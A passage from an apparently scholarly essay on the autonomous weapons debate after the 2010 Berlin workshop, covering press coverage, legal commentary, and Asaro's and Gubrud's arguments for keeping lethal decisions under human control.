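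The Register also printed part of the committee's press release, which said the statement would restrict drones such as the Predator and Reaper in uses like targeted killing in countries that are not at war. The statement contains no such restriction, and it does not name either drone or refer to targeted killing. Its closest passage is the belief about sovereignty. Anyone who read only the press release would have thought the participants had agreed on more than they had.

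The article ended with a serious objection, made ironically. It predicted that if the campaigners got their way, manned bombers would carry out bloodier strikes, and humanity would go back to "much safer weapons where human beings make the decisions", as at Dresden and in the fire raids on Tokyo. The raids on Dresden in February 1945 killed about 25,000 people, and a single night's raid on Tokyo the next month may have killed 100,000.

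The Berlin rule never depended on people deciding well, so the terrible decision to bomb Dresden does not refute it. Gubrud wrote that he claimed neither infallibility nor wisdom for people. Under the rule, an attack would need a human decision and would still have to comply with the laws of war. Autonomous bombers would have burned the same cities, because Allied leaders would have ordered them to. But people, unlike programs, can have second thoughts. Six weeks after the raid, Winston Churchill wrote a memorandum questioning the bombing of German cities to spread terror, though he soon replaced it with a milder version.

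Brzoska also gave the bombing of cities as an example of how available weapons shape what leaders decide to attack, even when the targets have little military importance. If he is right, the bombing of Dresden supports the case for arms control.

The prediction about manned bombers remains. If governments gave up drones and sent something worse, more civilians would die, and no principle about who decides would make up for that. But the statement would limit the Predator without banning it, and the likely alternative in 2010 was a jet with guided bombs. Drone manufacturers also often set a very low standard by comparing their products with the saturation bombing of the Second World War.

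The New York Times took the workshop more seriously. On 27 November, in the passage reposted in ICRAC's *New York Times* (2010), it reported that an international group including human rights advocates and government officials had called for agreements to limit tele-operated and autonomous weapons. It gave a good summary of the statement's least familiar idea, the argument about speed, using the example of a gun that shoots an attacker faster than a soldier could but without a soldier's attention to subtle details. But the passage does not mention that some participants disagreed, and none of the 21 signatories was listed as a government official.

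### The three prohibitions in late 2026

By October 2026 none of the three prohibitions had become international law. Governments were still working on a draft on autonomous weapons, the "rolling text", when Asaro (2025) spoke for ICRAC at the United Nations in *Statement on Ethical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee*, and the treaty conference that could act on the result is not due until November 2026. ICRAC had also narrowed its demand, with Asaro accepting that regulated weapons could autonomously target military objects such as vehicles and installations if people could supervise them, but not people or civilian objects. Russia has developed Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo and the kind of new carrier that Altmann feared, and New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. The American and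 Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that political promise does not limit the carriers. In space, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 still bans nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but no treaty bans other robotic weapons there.

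## Restating the claim in 2011 and 2012, before Human Rights Watch's report

The Berlin participants had asked governments to start a discussion about armed robots and to ban the autonomous ones. Over the next two years, lawyers and officials repeated the call for a discussion but mostly left out the ban.

Much of the case for a ban depended on technical limits that might not last. In 2012 two people from ICRAC tried to give the ban a basis that better technology could not weaken. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, and Mark Gubrud, in an essay on ICRAC's website, argued that people have a duty to keep the decision to kill in human hands. They disagreed about where this duty comes from.

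### Lawyers and officials after Berlin

Philip Alston, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had raised the subject a month before the workshop. In a report dated 23 August 2010, he wrote that lethal robots under less and less human control raised serious concerns, which human rights and humanitarian groups had left "almost entirely unexamined". According to Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), he also called for urgent consideration of the legal, ethical and moral implications, in war and outside it. When the Washington Post reported the call in October, its headline referred to a "study" of unmanned weapons.

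Marchant, Allenby and colleagues, in *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots* (2011), cited the UN call and the Berlin Statement as signs of growing concern. The group of eleven included Arkin, as well as a retired brigadier general, an arms control lawyer for the US Navy and two ethicists from the Naval Academy. In their introduction they quoted the Berlin call for a discussion, but they mentioned the proposed ban only in a later footnote. They described ICRAC as small and lacking momentum. They thought the wisdom of a treaty was "far from clear", but accepted the landmine campaign as a precedent.

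Marchant and colleagues suggested that a treaty could restrict acquiring, researching, testing, deploying, transferring or using the weapons, in any combination. Governments could also start with something weaker, such as a code of conduct, regular meetings of officials, a limited moratorium, or a "framework" agreement that contains few obligations at first and gains more over time. The 1985 ozone treaty worked this way, and governments added the Montreal Protocol to it two years later. Marchant and colleagues also suggested using the UN treaty on certain conventional weapons, which already restricted landmines and incendiary weapons. Governments later held the 2014 Geneva meeting under that treaty.

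Marchant and colleagues did not choose among these options. The group included both Arkin and a Navy lawyer, and might not have been able to agree. They borrowed David Collingridge's 1980 argument that at first nobody knows enough about a new technology to regulate it well, and that once they do, too many interests depend on it. They thought governments still had a short time in which to act.

The lawyers also worried that a civilian programmer might have to answer for what an autonomous weapon does, whereas Sparrow had argued that nobody fairly could. In an example they took from Singer, a bartender makes a gun with his hand to frighten a customer out of his hiccups, and a robot sentry shoots the bartender. They thought the sentry's programmer could conceivably be liable.

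Markus Wagner, a law professor at the University of Miami, took a position closer to Sparrow's. Asaro cited Wagner's 2011 article "Taking Humans Out of the Loop" for the point that a court may have nobody to convict, because serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind. He also cited it on weapons that engineers could already build, which would choose targets by themselves but fail the legal tests of distinction and proportionality. The article reached military lawyers too, and is among the first works cited in *Out of the loop* (2013), which a US Army officer at the Naval War College co-wrote.

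Wagner's *Autonomy in the Battlespace* (2012), a chapter in a book on the law of war, separated drones and other remotely controlled or automated systems from autonomous weapons, then under development, that would carry out missions without direct human input. Wagner thought the two groups raised different legal questions. ICRAC's founders had deliberately treated them together. Wagner's division is neater for legal purposes, since the rules on distinction and proportionality apply to a Predator crew much as they do to the crew of a jet.

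Officials were cautious as well. Jakob Kellenberger, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, told a conference in San Remo in September 2011 that programming a weapon to follow the law of war "may well prove impossible". He wanted governments to consider the legal and ethical questions before anyone developed such weapons. But he also said remotely controlled weapons or robots might sometimes cause fewer civilian casualties. That year the British defence ministry said it "currently" had no intention of developing weapons that operate without human intervention in the chain of command. It also warned against "losing our controlling humanity" and making war more likely. Paul Scharre, who worked in the office of the US defense secretary, wrote that software without common sense was liable to fail in situations its designers had not foreseen.

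Apart from the British remark about humanity, these were worries about whether the machines would work.

### Asaro's argument, premise by premise

Asaro's article appeared in the summer 2012 issue of the International Review of the Red Cross, alongside Sharkey's. He defined an autonomous weapon as any automated system that can start lethal force without the "specific, conscious, and deliberate decision" of a person. The US Air Force divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In Asaro's view, a system becomes autonomous when it does the "target" or "engage" step without direct human control. Its parts could be in different places, with a computer in one country using video from a drone over another to launch a missile from a third.

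His argument has these premises and this conclusion:

1. People have a right to life. Soldiers and governments may override it only under limited conditions, and never arbitrarily.
2. In war, the conditions include distinction, proportionality and military necessity, and applying them takes interpretation and judgement.
3. The judgement is part of what the law owes to the person who may die, so the right result is not enough without it.
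4. Only a responsible agent can hold the authority to make the judgement. A commander may pass it to a subordinate, whom he must then oversee, but a machine is not responsible for anything.
5. People therefore have a duty not to let a machine start lethal force unless a human being has judged, in each case, that it is morally and legally legitimate.

To show that the law requires judgement, Asaro used the Red Cross's guidance on when a civilian loses protection by joining in the fighting. The civilian's act must be likely to cause enough harm, cause it directly, and support one side against the other. Soldiers who see a man digging beside a road at night have to work out whether he is burying a bomb or repairing a pipe and, if it is a bomb, whether he means it for them or for a neighbour he is feuding with. Asaro wrote that chess was different because nobody has to interpret its rules, so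 a computer's victory over Garry Kasparov was a poor guide to what a computer could do with the law of war.

This shows that the task is hard for a machine, but difficulty is only a technical obstacle. Asaro doubted that any software could weigh contradictory interpretations of a law, and today's language models can at least write out the arguments on both sides. He needed the premise about what people are owed under the law because it does not depend on what software can do.

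He supported the claim by comparing war with a trial. He argued that due process is the right to question a rule and its application to your case before people who can understand you. Replacing the judge and jury with a program would destroy that right, even if the program made fewer mistakes.

The comparison is convincing for courts but much less so for battlefields. A soldier may lawfully shoot a sleeping enemy soldier without a hearing and without considering anything but which side he is on. The comparison works better for a civilian whom soldiers suspect of fighting, and better still outside war. Asaro wanted the same principle to cover policing, border control and prisons, where people have a right to due process.

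Someone who agrees with Arkin could reply to the claim that a commander cannot delegate to a machine by saying that he hasn't delegated anything, since he judged the attack legitimate when he launched the weapon, which is only a tool. The dispute then depends on what "each case" means. If it means each operation, a commander who launches a Harpy has made his judgement and the weapon meets the requirement. If it means each person killed, ordinary artillery does not meet it, because gunners rarely know who is under their shells. Asaro's phrase, each "use of force", does not settle which is meant.

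Asaro wrote that a person who approves targets as they stream down a screen may be "no better than an automaton". He required that the person have time to think, suitable training, good information and responsibility for the result, and he held that it is wrong to design a system that denies people these things. The Patriot crews of 2003 would not have met this standard, because they lacked enough time and good information. It is a better standard than "in the loop", because officials cannot meet it just by adding an approval button.

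### If the machine makes fewer mistakes

Asaro separated two questions that supporters of the weapons often merged: whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions to an acceptable standard, and whether it ought to make them at all. Even if a machine met that standard, the second question would remain open.

He also gave a practical reply that extended his earlier suggestion for Arkin's governor. If software could tell civilians from fighters better than soldiers do, he argued, an army should use it to advise them. He added that remote control already takes soldiers out of danger.

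The practical reply is stronger, and simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose software proposes 100 attacks, five of which would hit civilians, and a person must approve each one. If he rejects two of the five, three remain. He may also mistakenly reject ten lawful attacks, which hurts his side, but he cannot add a wrongful one. An army that cares about civilians should therefore prefer software with a person approving its attacks to software alone. This holds only if the person can do no more than approve or reject the software's proposals. If he may also attack against its advice, as Asaro's adviser would allow, he can add wrongful attacks of his own.

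The calculation also fails when waiting leads to civilian deaths, as when rockets are falling on a town. Asaro left it to treaty negotiators to settle cases such as missile defence and weapons that a person only supervises.

### His answer to "inevitable" and "incremental"

The law professors Anderson and Waxman had also written that a ban was unworkable because the weapons would arrive gradually anyway. Asaro, who also worked on the history of technology, replied that inventions look inevitable only in hindsight. Many attempts to sell the light bulb failed, he noted, and its success depended on electricity companies and other appliances. He also pointed to the electric car, which had existed for a century without anyone being sure it would replace the petrol car. Electric cars have since become common, partly because governments subsidised them and taxed or restricted the alternatives. This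 supports Asaro's point that people choose whether to adopt a technology, but it also shows that they can quickly adopt one they had long passed over.

Asaro thought that Anderson and Waxman had reversed the slippery slope argument, accepting the outcome because each step towards autonomy seemed acceptable to them. He started from the outcome, which he found unacceptable, and looked for an earlier point at which to stop. He chose the requirement that a person be "meaningfully involved" in each decision to use lethal force.

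Anderson and Waxman had also anticipated the moral objection, which they found hard to answer because it "stops with a moral principle that one either accepts or does not". Asaro disagreed that the argument stops there, because he thought the principle was already implicit in the law of war and in the idea of justice. Gubrud agreed with Anderson and Waxman that it does, but wanted a ban anyway.

### Gubrud's "Principle of Human Control"

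Gubrud meant his essay to be provocative. He recalled that when he presented the first draft in Berlin, he called "machines shall not decide to kill" the "kernel" of a future treaty. He wrote that almost everyone who considered the idea of such machines found it abhorrent, and that this feeling could motivate a campaign.

He called the rule the Principle of Human Control. According to him, the Berlin participants never claimed that law, philosophy or science could prove it. They declared a new principle because nobody had needed a rule against machines deciding to kill until machines came close to being able to.

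Gubrud then showed, unusually for a campaigner, how a defender of the weapons could answer the legal case for a ban. The law requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish "at all times" between civilians and combatants. The defender could reply that soldiers also fail at this, in smoke or under fire, so the law cannot demand perfection from a machine, and could add that the "parties" are usually states. A state might obey the rule by sending the weapons only where it expects fighters and accepting some risk of error.

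He did the same with proportionality. When commanders decide how much civilian harm is excessive, they have little to go on except examples and earlier judgements, which a programmer could put in a database. The prospect of later review keeps commanders careful, and people could review a machine's decisions too. This answers part of Sharkey's objection that proportionality has no formula, but review cannot deter a machine as it deters a commander.

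Much also depends on what the robot is compared with. If the alternative is a 500-pound bomb on the roof of a building, a robot that enters and shoots only people carrying weapons would probably kill fewer civilians. It looks worse than a tele-operated robot, but a tele-operated robot may lose its radio link or be too small to send back a clear picture. Gubrud concluded that someone who relied only on existing law would end up asking for careful regulation, so he needed another principle to rule the weapons out completely.

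### Homing missiles, cluster bombs and Phalanx

He tested that principle on a difficult case, missiles that already adjusted their own targeting after launch using crude target recognition. Better recognition is hard to object to if it makes a missile more likely to hit the right vehicle, but it also lets the missile choose between targets. A pilot who picks a truck for the missile to find has made the decision himself, but if he fires towards a valley and the missile picks a truck there, the missile has made it.

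Gubrud then imagined a missile that destroys itself or turns away to open ground if it detects people nearby or doesn't recognise a proper target. This missile is "in effect" deciding whether to kill, and nobody could step in during the last fraction of a second, though the ability to abort seems an obvious improvement.

I think this case is easier than he made it look, since a machine that cancels an attack does not start one. -- 

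Cluster munitions made the problem worse. The 2008 treaty that banned them exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and destroys or deactivates itself if it fails.
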